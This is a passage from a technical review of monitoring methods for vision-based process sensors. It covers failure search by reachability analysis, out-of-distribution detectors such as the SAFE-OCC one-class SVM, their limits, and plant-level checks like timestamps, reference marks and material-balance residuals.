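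Newer theory still relies on some form of the original condition. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a controller together and reports 100% safety on a model-car task where an earlier method reached 93%, but its hard guarantee holds only with a valid upper bound on the perception error. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the physical state alone, so its certificates apply to the loop with that network rather than the one with the real camera. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects readings during operation for environmental factors that experts named beforehand.

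### Searching for images that make the loop fail

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) looked for the failures directly, using a simulated light aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a proportional controller steers by those two readings. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres or more from the centreline.

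One study searched for camera images that cause an aircraft to steer off the runway. There are too many possible images to test them all, so the study searched the aircraft's states, which have only three dimensions. It divided the states into a grid of about a million points, used a flight simulator to draw the camera image at each point, and recorded the steering command that the image produced. Using these commands and the equations of motion, it worked backwards from the edge of the runway to find every starting point from which the aircraft would leave it. The images along those paths cause the failures. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a full run from every starting point.

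One group of failures came from a marking at the side of the runway, which the network mistook for the centreline. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly from the same place at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce this failure once. A level sensor would make a similar error if it mistook the edge of a smear for the surface of the melt.

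The search needs a simulator that can draw the right image for any state, under conditions that someone has chosen. An extruder has few states, so covering them would be easy. Getting the images right would be harder, because the search cannot find failures caused by splatter if the simulator never draws it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) instead starts from recorded failures and sorts them automatically into groups, so it can identify causes only after failures have happened. Applied to collisions of a simulated indoor robot, it recovered causes that researchers had previously found by hand, such as glass doors and featureless walls.

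*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), a follow-up to the runway study, added time of day and cloud cover to the search. It also found that the size of a reading error is a poor guide to its consequences. From some starting points the aircraft recovered despite a large error by the network, while from others a small error grew into a failure. A single tolerance τ is therefore a simplification, because the error a process can tolerate depends on where it is and which way it is moving.

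The researchers trained a second network to recognise images that lead to failure, and set its threshold to catch 99.5% of them. That figure holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. At Newark, a runway absent from the training data, the network caught 98.1% of the failures in clear weather. At San Francisco it caught 99.9% of the failures but misjudged more than a quarter of all images, and nearly all the misjudged images were safe. It was also poor at predicting failures caused by yellow runway lines, which none of its training runways had.

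## When an image counts as novel, and when novelty makes the reading wrong

A *novelty detector* is a program that scores how much a new image differs from the training images. Plant operators need to know whether the reading is wrong, which is a slightly different question.

Researchers were already comparing the two on an industrial measurement in the early 1990s. Pipelines from offshore platforms often carry oil, water and gas mixed together, which saves the cost of separating them at sea. The operator still has to know how much of the flow is oil, to manage the reservoir and to account for the oil when it changes hands. According to *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), problems like this are often too hard to model from first principles, but a network can learn them given enough labelled data.

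In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop (1994) argued that industry made little use of neural networks partly because nobody could show that their outputs would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error, proposed a way to measure novelty, and compared the novelty of the pipeline neural network's inputs with the reliability of its outputs.

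Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, a recent comparison of novelty detectors, cite Bishop's paper for a method called kernel density estimation. It places a small bell curve K on each of the n training examples and averages their heights at the new input x:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} K(x - x_k) \qquad\qquad s(x) = -\log \hat p(x)$$

Where training examples are dense, p̂ is high and the *novelty score* s is low. Far from all training examples, s is high. This works well for a few measurements on a pipe, but a camera image has many thousands of brightness values, and it is much less clear what "unlike" the training examples should mean.

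### Three definitions

Let V be an image, φ(V) its features, ŷ(V) the reading and y the true value. An image can be unusual in three ways:

- **Novel in distribution:** the image is improbable under the distribution p that produced the training images, so p(V) < c for some cutoff c.
- **Novel in features:** the image's features are further than some distance r from those of every training image, so ‖φ(V) − φ(V_k)‖ > r for all k.
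- **Harmful:** the reading is corrupted, meaning that its error |ŷ(V) − y| exceeds the tolerance τ.

Novelty in distribution has no sharp boundary and depends on p, which nobody knows, although it sounds the most natural. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It was right on 94% of the original photographs, and on 80%, 55% and 38% when the researchers brightened them by factors of 2, 3 and 4. They ask whether the images brightened by a factor of 2 should count as novel, and there is no objective answer. A standard survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), leaves it to each application to define the distribution. For an extruder, engineers might choose "a clean lens, the usual camera position and the polymers we make now".

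Whether an image's features count as novel depends on the sensor as well as the image. Two networks trained on the same video can compute different features, so an image may be novel for one but not the other. Retraining a sensor also changes its features, so the distances must be recalculated.

A novel image matters in the plant only if it makes the reading wrong. Pulsipher and colleagues point out that this error can't be computed in real time, because the true state is unknown in a real control system. But engineers can measure errors beforehand on labelled images. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a detector by whether it catches errors in such a test, rather than by whether it can tell altered images from unaltered ones. They compared six detectors both ways and got different rankings.

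### Familiar or novel, right or wrong

Novelty and error can combine in four ways. In the extruder, they might look like this:

- **Familiar and right:** the lens is clean, the vessel is 75% full and the sensor reads 75%.
- **Novel and wrong:** splatter makes a vessel that is 90% full read as 60%.
- **Novel but harmless:** someone leaves a yellow hose at the edge of the view. No training image contains a hose, but it is far from the melt and the reading stays at 75%.
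- **Familiar-looking but wrong:** the video freezes on a good picture taken when the vessel was 60% full, and the level then rises to 75%.

A moved camera can also produce a familiar-looking image with a wrong reading. Suppose the vessel's wall is plain and each percentage point of level takes up four rows of pixels. If the camera's bracket slips and everything in view moves up 40 rows, a vessel that is 60% full looks 70% full. With no landmarks to reveal the shift, the image could easily pass for a training image.

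The pendulum experiment contains an approximate example of each combination. Pulsipher and colleagues tested two versions of their detector, one using features from an early layer of the network and the other from a late layer. These are the results for sensor G, which they trained on clean and splattered images:

| Test images | Average error | Approximate angle | Flagged, early layer | Flagged, late layer |
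|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.019 | 1° | 2% | 0% |
| Fog | 0.975 | 58° | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 0.069 | 4° | 100% | 10% |
| Shifted camera | 0.660 | 38° | 26% | 42% |

The early-layer version rejects every blurred image, although most of the readings are probably good enough if the control task can tolerate errors of 10°. Both versions accept most of the shifted images, whose average error is nearly ten times larger. Some of those images had barely shifted, though, and the averages do not show whether the unflagged images were the ones with large errors.

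### Whether novelty can stand in for error

The case for using a novelty detector anyway rests on four premises:

1. The sensor is accurate on images that resemble its training images.
2. An image that resembles the training images shows the process as it is now, from the usual camera position.
3. The sensor is usually wrong on images that do not resemble its training images.
4. The novelty score measures resemblance in the respects that affect the reading.

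If these are true, the plant can use readings with low scores and reject those with high ones.

**Accuracy on familiar images** is the easiest premise to check, because engineers can set aside some labelled images and measure the errors. Pendulum sensor A passes, with an error of about 1.4° on clean images. Sensor B does worse, with an error of about 17° on blocked images, which count as familiar because it was trained on them.

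Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every novel image and accepts every normal one. They tested it with two networks on 27 mixtures of normal and novel images. The perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors when the novel images showed kinds of objects that were not in the training set, because those errors occurred on normal images. It missed a larger share when the novel images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of normal ones.

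In a plant, the share of errors that occur on familiar images could be larger still, because novel images are rare. Suppose a sensor is wrong on 0.5% of familiar images and 50% of novel ones, and one image in 100 is novel. In 10,000 images, it would make about 50 errors on familiar images and 50 on novel ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch only half the errors.

No detector can check from the image alone whether a familiar image shows the present state. The network learns in training how images V correspond to true values y, so that pairing has to stay the same. A frozen frame breaks the pairing because it is an ordinary picture from an earlier moment. The picture is as probable as before, so its novelty score is as low as when the camera took it.

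Error on novel images varies with the disturbance. Sensor A was off by about 70° in fog but only 9° with blur. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also found a large gap between disturbances, using a network that locates the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They counted a picture as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

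One of their monitors works without the network, checking four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of the pictures, and the monitor rejected 95% of all the pictures. This caught nearly all the errors, but the network had handled about 70% of the rejected pictures correctly.

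The most doubtful premise is **that the score measures the right kind of resemblance**. Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the network's last layer before its output and flags values outside the ranges seen in correct detections. On ordinary test pictures, it caught as many errors as the picture-property monitor and rejected fewer than half as many good results. But under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures, and this monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. The noise was obvious in the pictures, but the network's internal values mostly stayed within their usual ranges.

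### When two images give the same features

A detector that uses only the sensor's features has a limit that better design cannot remove. The sensor computes its reading from the features, and the detector computes its score from the same features:

$$\hat y(V) = h(\varphi(V)) \qquad\qquad s(V) = d(\varphi(V))$$

Suppose two images V₁ and V₂ have identical features. Then the readings are identical, and so are the novelty scores. If the true values y₁ and y₂ differ, the shared reading ŷ cannot be right for both:

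$$|y_1 - y_2| \;\le\; |\hat y - y_1| + |\hat y - y_2|$$

So if the true values are more than 2τ apart, at least one of the two readings is corrupted. If V₁ is an everyday image that the detector has to accept, the detector must also accept V₂.

Suppose a level sensor's features record only the height of the topmost edge that is bright above and dark below. In one image, the lens is clean and the melt is at 60%. In another, the melt is at 90%, but a pale smear covers its surface and the smear's lower edge lies at the 60% mark. Both images produce the same features, so the sensor reads 60% for both. A detector that examined the pixels might notice the smear's texture, which the features omit. But even a pixel-based detector could not identify a frozen frame from the image alone, because the frame is identical to one that was once correct.

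Two images probably rarely produce exactly the same features, but a near match is enough to defeat a feature-based detector. If the features differ by less than they normally vary from one frame to the next, no usable threshold will separate the images. Some training methods make near matches more likely. The distance-estimating network OpenDepth, for instance, learned to compute nearly the same features from a disturbed picture as from its clean original. This improves the readings when it works, but when a reading is still wrong, it may also remove the evidence that the detector needs.

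### The criticism from image classification

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to feature-based detection as a whole. Feature-based methods test whether an image's features are far from those seen in training. The paper argues that this is different from testing whether the image comes from another distribution, and that no adjustment to the scoring rule can remove the difference.

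Their experiments used classifiers, networks that assign each image to a category. One classifier learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers then showed it dogs and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how widely the features normally vary. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.537 for the dogs, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so it gave cats and dogs nearly the same features.

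Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and novel images to find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has the novel images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of novel images was below 0.95 for the largest network they tested, which had been trained on images from across the internet.

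Features unrelated to the novelty caused further errors. When the researchers used the novel images to choose which combinations of features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 0.10 on average. The best combinations for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a designer could not have made one choice beforehand that suited every set.

Estimating the probability of an image directly does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number x, where normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A detector that knows the normal curve exactly flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC works out to about 0.86. A detector that uses x as its score, and so flags only high values, reaches about 0.92. It does better because the novel values happen to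 be mostly higher than the normal ones, which cannot be learned from the normal data.

### What a sensor designer can reply

The designer of a vision sensor can accept most of this and still use features, because controlling the plant does not require knowing which distribution an image came from. If light fog barely changes the features, it barely changes the reading either, so the detector should not flag the image. Pulsipher and colleagues use this argument against detectors built separately from the sensor, which may reject images whose novelty hardly affects the reading.

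The reply has a gap, which is easiest to see when the last layer is a weighted sum, ŷ = w·φ + b. A change in the features at right angles to w has no effect on the reading, but an ordinary distance still counts it and may raise a false alarm. Counting only changes along w would avoid these false alarms but miss silent corrupted readings. Since w·φ is the reading minus a constant, the detector would only check whether the reading is plausible, and a silent corrupted reading is plausible by definition. Useful evidence must therefore come partly from features that do not affect the reading but tend to change when something else shifts it. For example, fog might weaken both the edge of the melt, which determines the reading, and the texture of the wall, which doesn't. How well a feature-based detector works depends on how reliably such side effects occur.

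The criticism fully applies when the sensor reads a smear as the surface, like the dog that looks like a cat. It also applies to tuning. Choosing the features that best reveal fog may make the detector worse at finding splatter, so an engineer should test it on disturbances that were not used to choose the features.

Li and colleagues also advise deciding deliberately whether a network should handle a change or flag it. One common method trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unusual images, so that it will flag others like them. In their test, this lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. For a plant, it probably makes sense to train the sensor to handle common disturbances that can be simulated, such as light fog, and use a detector to flag the rest.

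### Evidence from networks that output numbers

Most research on novelty detection concerns classifiers. The results of Yu and colleagues are especially relevant because they tested 15 detectors on networks that predict a number, such as a material's stiffness or refractive index, from its atomic structure. In each test, they left one group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, out of the training set and treated it as novel.

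The detectors did little better than guessing. Across 264 combinations of network, property and left-out group, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531. Kernel density estimation averaged 0.518, and the one-class support vector machine, the type of detector used in SAFE-OCC, averaged 0.496.

In 111 of the 264 combinations, however, the network was no less accurate on the left-out "novel" materials than on familiar ones. In the other 153, detection tended to be better where the network's error was larger. For the best detector, AUROC was about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the error on novel materials relative to familiar ones, though the size of the error accounted for only 45% of the variation in that detector's results.

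Yu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to discard the predictions with the highest novelty scores. On a scale where discarding at random scores 0 and discarding the worst predictions first scores 1, the detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37.

For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups could not separate novel from familiar materials using the network's features. The inputs differed, but the network had dropped the difference, which is the identical-features limit in practice. For example, the network may need little more than the density and the average bond stiffness to predict how strongly a material resists compression.

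The materials results come from networks for atomic structures, and a missing crystal group is a subtler change than splatter across a lens. The pendulum detectors caught all the fogged images that were novel to the sensor. The discouraging materials results are a better guide to slight changes, such as a thin film on the lens or a small camera movement.

*Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for a network that simulates the motion of electrically conducting fluids. Its warning score measures how far the simulation ends from its starting point after the network runs it forwards and then backwards. Setting aside the 20% of predictions with the highest expected error cut the average error by 15%. Early in the simulation, the score was higher for a type of flow absent from the training data than for any of the 50 familiar runs. The separation weakened later, with an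 AUROC between 0.64 and 0.88. The test included only one unfamiliar flow.

### Checks that do not depend on the image looking strange

When a familiar-looking image gives a wrong reading, evidence of the error has to come from timing, fixed objects, or knowledge of the process. Dario and colleagues note that vision tasks often have no simple alternative source of the same information. A process plant, however, can usually check the reading against flow meters, valve positions and the law of conservation of mass.

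**Frame timestamps** catch frozen video. The camera attaches the capture time to each frame, and the software rejects frames older than, say, half a second. The time has to come from the camera, because the receiving computer may put a new timestamp on an old picture. Software can also compare successive frames pixel by pixel. A live camera always produces some random noise, so two identical frames in a row are suspicious.

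**Fixed reference marks** show whether the camera has moved. Engineers paint marks on the vessel or use existing bolts, and the software checks that they are still at their recorded positions in the image. If a mark has moved up by 40 rows and each point of level spans four rows, the level reading is about 10 points too high. Two or more marks also reveal a changed zoom, because the distance between them changes. If splatter covers a mark, the software can't find it, which is also a reason for an alarm.

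**Limits on the rate of change** catch sudden jumps. In the extruder model, the level can't rise or fall faster than 1.25 points per second, even with the valve fully open or shut. At ten images per second, the limit between images is 0.125 points plus an allowance for noise. A reading that drops by 10 points from one image to the next must be wrong, even if the image looks ordinary.

Operating conditions can rule out some images in advance. Dario and colleagues used the aircraft's position and angle to reject pictures taken outside the approach path they had designed the system for. In a plant, the production schedule shows when a transparent polymer is due, so the control system can stop using a sensor trained only on opaque polymers before the first unfamiliar image arrives.

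**A material balance** catches readings that disagree with the flows. The amount in the vessel can change only by what goes in minus what comes out, so the control system can predict the level and compare it with the reading. The gap between the two is called the *residual*. Over a window of W seconds, it is

$$r(t) = \hat y(t) - \left[\hat y(t-W) + a\int_{t-W}^{t}\big(q_{in}(s) - q_{out}(s)\big)\,ds\right]$$

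where q_in and q_out are the flows in and out, and a converts flow into a change of level. An alarm sounds when |r| exceeds a threshold set from normal operation.

Suppose the reading freezes at the 60% setpoint and the feed pressure then rises. Measured in equivalent valve opening, the inflow is 52 and the outflow is still 50, and a is 0.025. After 60 seconds, the balance predicts a level of 60 + 0.025 × 2 × 60 = 63%. The reading is still 60%, so the residual is −3 points. With a threshold of 2 points, the alarm sounds after 40 seconds, when the true level is 62%, well short of the trip point.

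This works only if a flow meter measures the feed. A balance based on the valve's position would not show the fault, because the valve has not moved.

Flow-meter errors limit how long the window can be. If the meter reads 1% high, the predicted level drifts upwards by 0.75 points per minute, or 45 points in an hour, so the calculation has to restart often from a recent camera reading. But that reading may already be wrong. If splatter lowers the camera reading by 10 points, the residual jumps to −10, but once the splatter is older than the window, the starting and current readings contain the same error and it cancels out. The alarm therefore has to stay on until someone has checked the camera.

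**A second instrument** can detect an error that has been there for hours. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists a backup system as one remedy for faulty sensors. The backup should not be prone to the same failures as the first instrument. A second camera in the same fog may agree with the first while both are wrong, and the extruder's ordinary level instruments are least reliable during startup and shutdown. With only two instruments, a disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong.

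Most of these checks miss a film that builds up slowly on the lens, because the frames are current, the marks are in place, and a drift of 1 point per hour adds less than 0.02 points to the residual in a one-minute window. If there is no second instrument, a technician can measure the error directly by wiping the lens while the process is steady and noting how far the reading jumps.

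## Detecting novelty from the sensor's own features

A vision sensor computes thousands of features from each image to produce a reading. Sensor-Activated Feature Extraction One-Class Classification (SAFE-OCC) passes those features to a *one-class classifier*, which learns a boundary around normal examples only and flags anything outside it as novel.

Pulsipher and colleagues built their detector mostly from existing parts. They credit earlier work that ran one-class classifiers on features from networks trained for other purposes, and the ExxonMobil patent had outlined a detector based on the sensor's features. Pulsipher and colleagues took the features from the same network that produces the sensor's readings and tested how well that works.

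### From feature maps to a short list of numbers

A *block* in a convolutional network is one round of filtering and shrinking. Each filter in a block outputs a *feature map*, which shows where the filter's pattern appears. In one of the networks that Pulsipher and colleagues trained, the last block outputs 256 four-by-four maps, or 4,096 numbers. Thousands of features can be too many to train an effective one-class classifier, so SAFE-OCC reduces each map to one number, leaving 256 features.

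If P is one map, with rows r and columns c, there are three ways to reduce it:

$$g_{\max}(P) = \max_{r,c} P_{rc} \qquad g_{\text{mean}}(P) = \frac{1}{RC}\sum_{r,c} P_{rc} \qquad g_{\text{2D}}(P) = \sum_{r,c} a_r\, b_c\, P_{rc}$$

Here R and C are the numbers of rows and columns. The maximum measures how strongly the pattern appears at its strongest point, and the mean measures how much of it there is overall. The third option is two-directional two-dimensional principal component analysis (2D²PCA), a technique from face recognition. It is a weighted sum, with a weight a for each row and b for each column. The column weights come from the matrix

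$$\Sigma_b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (P^{(k)} - \bar P)^{T}(P^{(k)} - \bar P)$$

where k runs over the K training images and P̄ is the average map. The vector b is the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue, which is the combination of columns that varies most across the training images. The row weights come from the same formula with the two brackets' transposes swapped. Unlike the maximum, this weighted sum depends on where the pattern appears. If a strong response moves from one corner of the map to another, the maximum stays the same but the weighted sum usually changes.

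The detector then standardises each number by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, maps with large values would dominate the comparison. One version of the detector caught under 1% of noisy images without this step and 100% with it.

Ordinary principal component analysis can then shorten the list of features further. Pulsipher and colleagues used it only to plot the features in three dimensions, where the clean and disturbed images were already almost completely separate.

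### The one-class support vector machine

SAFE-OCC can use any one-class classifier. Pulsipher and colleagues chose a one-class support vector machine, which is quick to train and available in standard software. It compares two standardised lists of features, u and v, with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar they are:

$$\kappa(u, v) = \exp\left(-\gamma\, \lVert u - v\rVert^2\right)$$

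The similarity is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the constant γ. In the pendulum tests, γ was 1/n, where n is the number of features. The average squared distance between two standardised training images is about 2n, so two images that far apart have a similarity of e⁻², or about 0.14, whatever the value of n.

The novelty score of a new image compares it with the training images:

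$$s(v) = \rho - \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \kappa(v, v_k)$$

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1. The sum is therefore an average similarity to the training images, and ρ is the lowest similarity that still counts as normal. An image is novel if its score is above zero. (The SAFE-OCC paper flags low values in its formulas and high values in its plots. Here a higher score always means more novel.)

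Training chooses the weights and ρ. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, give the standard form of the problem:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k - \rho \qquad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(v_k) \ge \rho - \xi_k,\;\; \xi_k \ge 0$$

Φ maps each image to a point in a new space, where the dot product of two points equals the kernel similarity of their images. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, with similar images close together. Training searches for a flat boundary that separates the training images from the centre of the sphere and is as far from the centre as possible. In the original feature space, this boundary curves around the training images.

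Each ξ measures how far a training image falls on the wrong side of the cut, and ν limits the share of training images that may do so. Pulsipher and colleagues set ν to 0.0001 because they were confident that every training image was normal. With about 5,400 training images, that limit is about half an image, so in effect the boundary has to include all of them. Most of the weights α are usually zero, and the detector needs to store only the images with non-zero weights, called *support vectors*.

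### A worked example with two features

Suppose a level sensor has two features, its responses to the melt's edge and to the texture of the vessel wall. Four training images cover every combination of an edge response of 2.2 or 2.6 and a texture response of 0.5 or 0.7. The edge response has an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the texture response has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standardised images therefore lie at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

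With two features, γ is 1/2. The four images are arranged symmetrically, so each gets a weight of 1/4. A training image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.135 to each of the two nearest corners and 0.018 to the opposite one. The average, 0.322, becomes ρ, so all four images lie exactly on the boundary.

The table gives the scores for five new images of a vessel that is 75% full. The readings come from the earlier toy sensor, which multiplies the edge response by 25 and adds 15.

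| New image | Edge | Texture | Standardised | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean image | 2.40 | 0.60 | (0, 0) | 75% | −0.046 |
| Faint haze, 5% less contrast | 2.28 | 0.57 | (−0.6, −0.3) | 72% | −0.042 |
| Haze, 20% less contrast | 1.92 | 0.48 | (−2.4, −1.2) | 63% | 0.221 |
| Fog, 50% less contrast | 1.20 | 0.30 | (−6, −3) | 45% | 0.322 |
| Wall repainted with smooth paint | 2.40 | 0.20 | (0, −4) | 75% | 0.319 |

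The detector accepts the faint haze, which lowers accuracy by only 3 points, and flags the two images with large errors. It also flags the repainted wall, although the reading is correct, because the texture feature has changed and the detector gives it as much weight as the edge feature.

The repainted wall scores almost as high as the thick fog because the score can never exceed ρ. Once an image is well outside the boundary, its similarity to every training image is practically zero, and moving it further away barely changes the score. The score is therefore good for a yes-or-no decision but poor at ranking severe disturbances.

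### The case for using the sensor's features

The main argument for SAFE-OCC is that an image change that doesn't affect the sensor's features can't alter the reading, so the detector needn't flag it. In the conference abstract *Computer Vision Aided Process Control*, Pulsipher, Coutinho and Zavala warn that detectors with their own feature space lack this link to the reading and may be "overly conservative".

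SAFE-OCC also takes less work than the usual alternative, an *autoencoder*, which is a network trained to compress and rebuild images. An autoencoder does this badly for images unlike its training data. Engineers have to design and train the autoencoder in addition to the sensor's network, whereas SAFE-OCC uses the sensor's existing features and fits a support vector machine to them, which takes little computing.

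Pulsipher and colleagues did not run an autoencoder on the pendulum images, so the claim that SAFE-OCC raises fewer needless alarms rests on argument rather than measurement. The argument is also weaker for the actual method than for the general idea, because the sensor's final layers receive all the numbers in the last block's maps, while the detector receives one number per map. A disturbance could rearrange a map and change the reading without changing that number. And as the repainted wall shows, a change that reaches the detector's features need not affect the reading.

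The argument is weakest for a detector that uses features from an early block, because later blocks may discard much of what the early one picks up. This weakness matters because the experiments suggest that a plant needs an early detector as well as a late one.

### Early and late layers

Pulsipher and colleagues tried 36 versions of the detector on pendulum sensor A, the one trained only on clean images. They varied the block, the point within the block, the way of reducing each map and the scaling. The maximum and 2D²PCA were both in the trial, but the mean was not. These are the percentages of novel images caught by four versions, all with standardised features from the end of a block:

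| Block | Reduction | Blur | Blockages | Shift | Fog, noise, splatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | maximum | 100 | 74.61 | 74.87 | 100 |
| First | 2D²PCA | 5.47 | 89.84 | 76.95 | 100 |
| Last | maximum | 0 | 100 | 90.49 | 100 |
| Last | 2D²PCA | 0 | 100 | 96.35 | 100 |

They chose the versions in the top and bottom rows, here called the early and late detectors, and recommend running both and counting an image as novel if either detector flags it. For sensor A, the pair catches every blurred and every blocked image, which neither detector does alone.

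They attribute this to scale. Blurring softens the small edges that the first block picks out. The last block responds to larger shapes, and a blurred pendulum keeps its shape, so the late detector accepts the image and the sensor still reads the angle with an average error of about 9°. A grey patch across the pendulum breaks up the shape, but the patch's small edges may look much like the edges that were there before.

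Detecting blur must depend on how the map is reduced as well as on depth, because the first block with 2D²PCA misses nearly all the blurred images. Blurring spreads an edge out without removing it. If a response of 2.4 at one point becomes 0.8 at three neighbouring points, the maximum falls by two thirds while the sum stays at 2.4. A weighted sum with similar weights for neighbouring points would also barely change. So the early detector probably catches blur because it combines fine detail with a measure of peak strength.

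A study of chest X-rays independently supports using several depths. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured novelty after every step of a network that classifies X-rays. Grey squares pasted onto the images were easiest to detect in the early layers, and white rings at a different depth. Tuning a weighted combination of layers to detect one of these shapes made it worse at detecting the other.

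They then trained networks on patients without implanted devices and tested them on patients with pacemakers. At the last hidden layer, where researchers most often measure novelty, the AUROC was 0.571 in one network and 0.558 in another, little better than guessing. At the best layer it was 0.751 and 0.764. They also tried to detect two kinds of novelty at once, using four detectors at different depths and raising an alarm if any of them fired. This gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on normal and novel images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best single combined score. The researchers used the novel images to set the four thresholds, so a plant should probably expect accuracy below 71.4%.

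Engineers also cannot simply copy the layer that worked in another study. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) chose the layer that best separated normal images from a sample of novel ones, and the best layer changed when the same network design was trained on a different image collection.

The pendulum experiment has a similar weakness. Pulsipher and colleagues chose their two detectors after seeing how all 36 performed on sensor A with the same six disturbances, so the results for sensor A probably overstate how well the detectors work. Sensors B to G, each trained on clean images plus one disturbance, give a fairer test, although the disturbances are of the same six kinds.

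### Where both detectors miss

The seven sensors give 36 combinations of a sensor and a disturbance it was not trained on. In 29 of them, at least one of the two detectors caught 95% or more of the novel images. The early detector accepted between 95.7% and 99.7% of normal images, and the late one accepted between 96.3% and 100%. If both run, their combined false alarms could reach 4.2% of normal images for sensor A and 7.2% for sensor B. Pulsipher and colleagues say that a slightly higher threshold removes nearly all of these false alarms, but they don't report how many more novel images it lets through.

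The table shows the other seven combinations. Their results are reported separately for each detector, so the share of images caught by the pair is a range. The low end is the share if one detector catches only images the other also catches, and the high end is the share if the two overlap as little as possible.

| Sensor and its added training images | Novel images | Average error | Early detector | Late detector | Either detector |
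|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, blockages | Blur | 0.197 | 21.68% | 2.02% | 22–24% |
| B, blockages | Shift | 0.958 | 11.65% | 38.09% | 38–50% |
| D, fog | Blur | 0.143 | 87.89% | 0.13% | 88% |
| D, fog | Noise | 0.382 | 1.30% | 39.06% | 39–40% |
| D, fog | Shift | 0.972 | 27.93% | 74.48% | 74–100% |
| E, noise | Shift | 0.774 | 28.58% | 91.67% | 92–100% |
| G, splatter | Shift | 0.660 | 26.17% | 42.45% | 42–69% |

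Some of the images were shifted only slightly, so some of the misses may be harmless. Pulsipher and colleagues do not report the sensor's error on the missed images alone, which a plant needs because those readings go on to the controller.

The published averages do allow a rough check. For sensor B on shifted images, the pair misses at least 50.26% of the images. Suppose the readings on those images were good, with an average error of 0.174 (about 10°). To bring the overall average up to 0.958, the flagged images would need an average error of

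$$\frac{0.958 - 0.5026 \times 0.174}{0.4974} \approx 1.75$$

That corresponds to about 120° and is much worse than random guessing, which gives about 1.27. Many of the missed images far more likely had large errors. The same sum for sensor D on noisy images gives 0.69, or about 40°, which is quite possible. The misses might then be mostly harmless, but the averages are not enough to tell.

The gaps are largest for sensors trained on disturbed images. Sensor A's two detectors caught all the noisy images. Sensor D, which also trained on fog, had an error on noisy images only about a third lower than sensor A's, but its two detectors caught at most 40% of those images. On shifted images, sensor B's error was higher than sensor A's (0.958 compared with 0.750), and its detectors caught at most half of the images, while sensor A's caught at least 96%.

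This happens partly because the boundary has to enclose every training image, including the disturbed ones. Standardising adds to the effect. In the two-feature example, adding a foggy copy of each training image raises the standard deviation of the edge response from 0.2 to 0.62 and lowers its average from 2.4 to 1.8. The image with 20% haze moves from 2.4 standard deviations below the average to 0.2 standard deviations above it. Training on disturbances can make a sensor more accurate, as the pendulum experiment showed, but engineers should retest both the sensor and the detector afterwards.

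One remedy is to train the detector only on images that the sensor reads correctly, as Dario and colleagues do with their runway monitor. Engineers could compare the vision sensor's reading of each training image with the label and drop the image if the error exceeds the tolerance τ. For sensor B, this would remove many of the images in which a blockage completely hides the pendulum. Pulsipher and colleagues blame those images for the missed blur.

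### The error on accepted images

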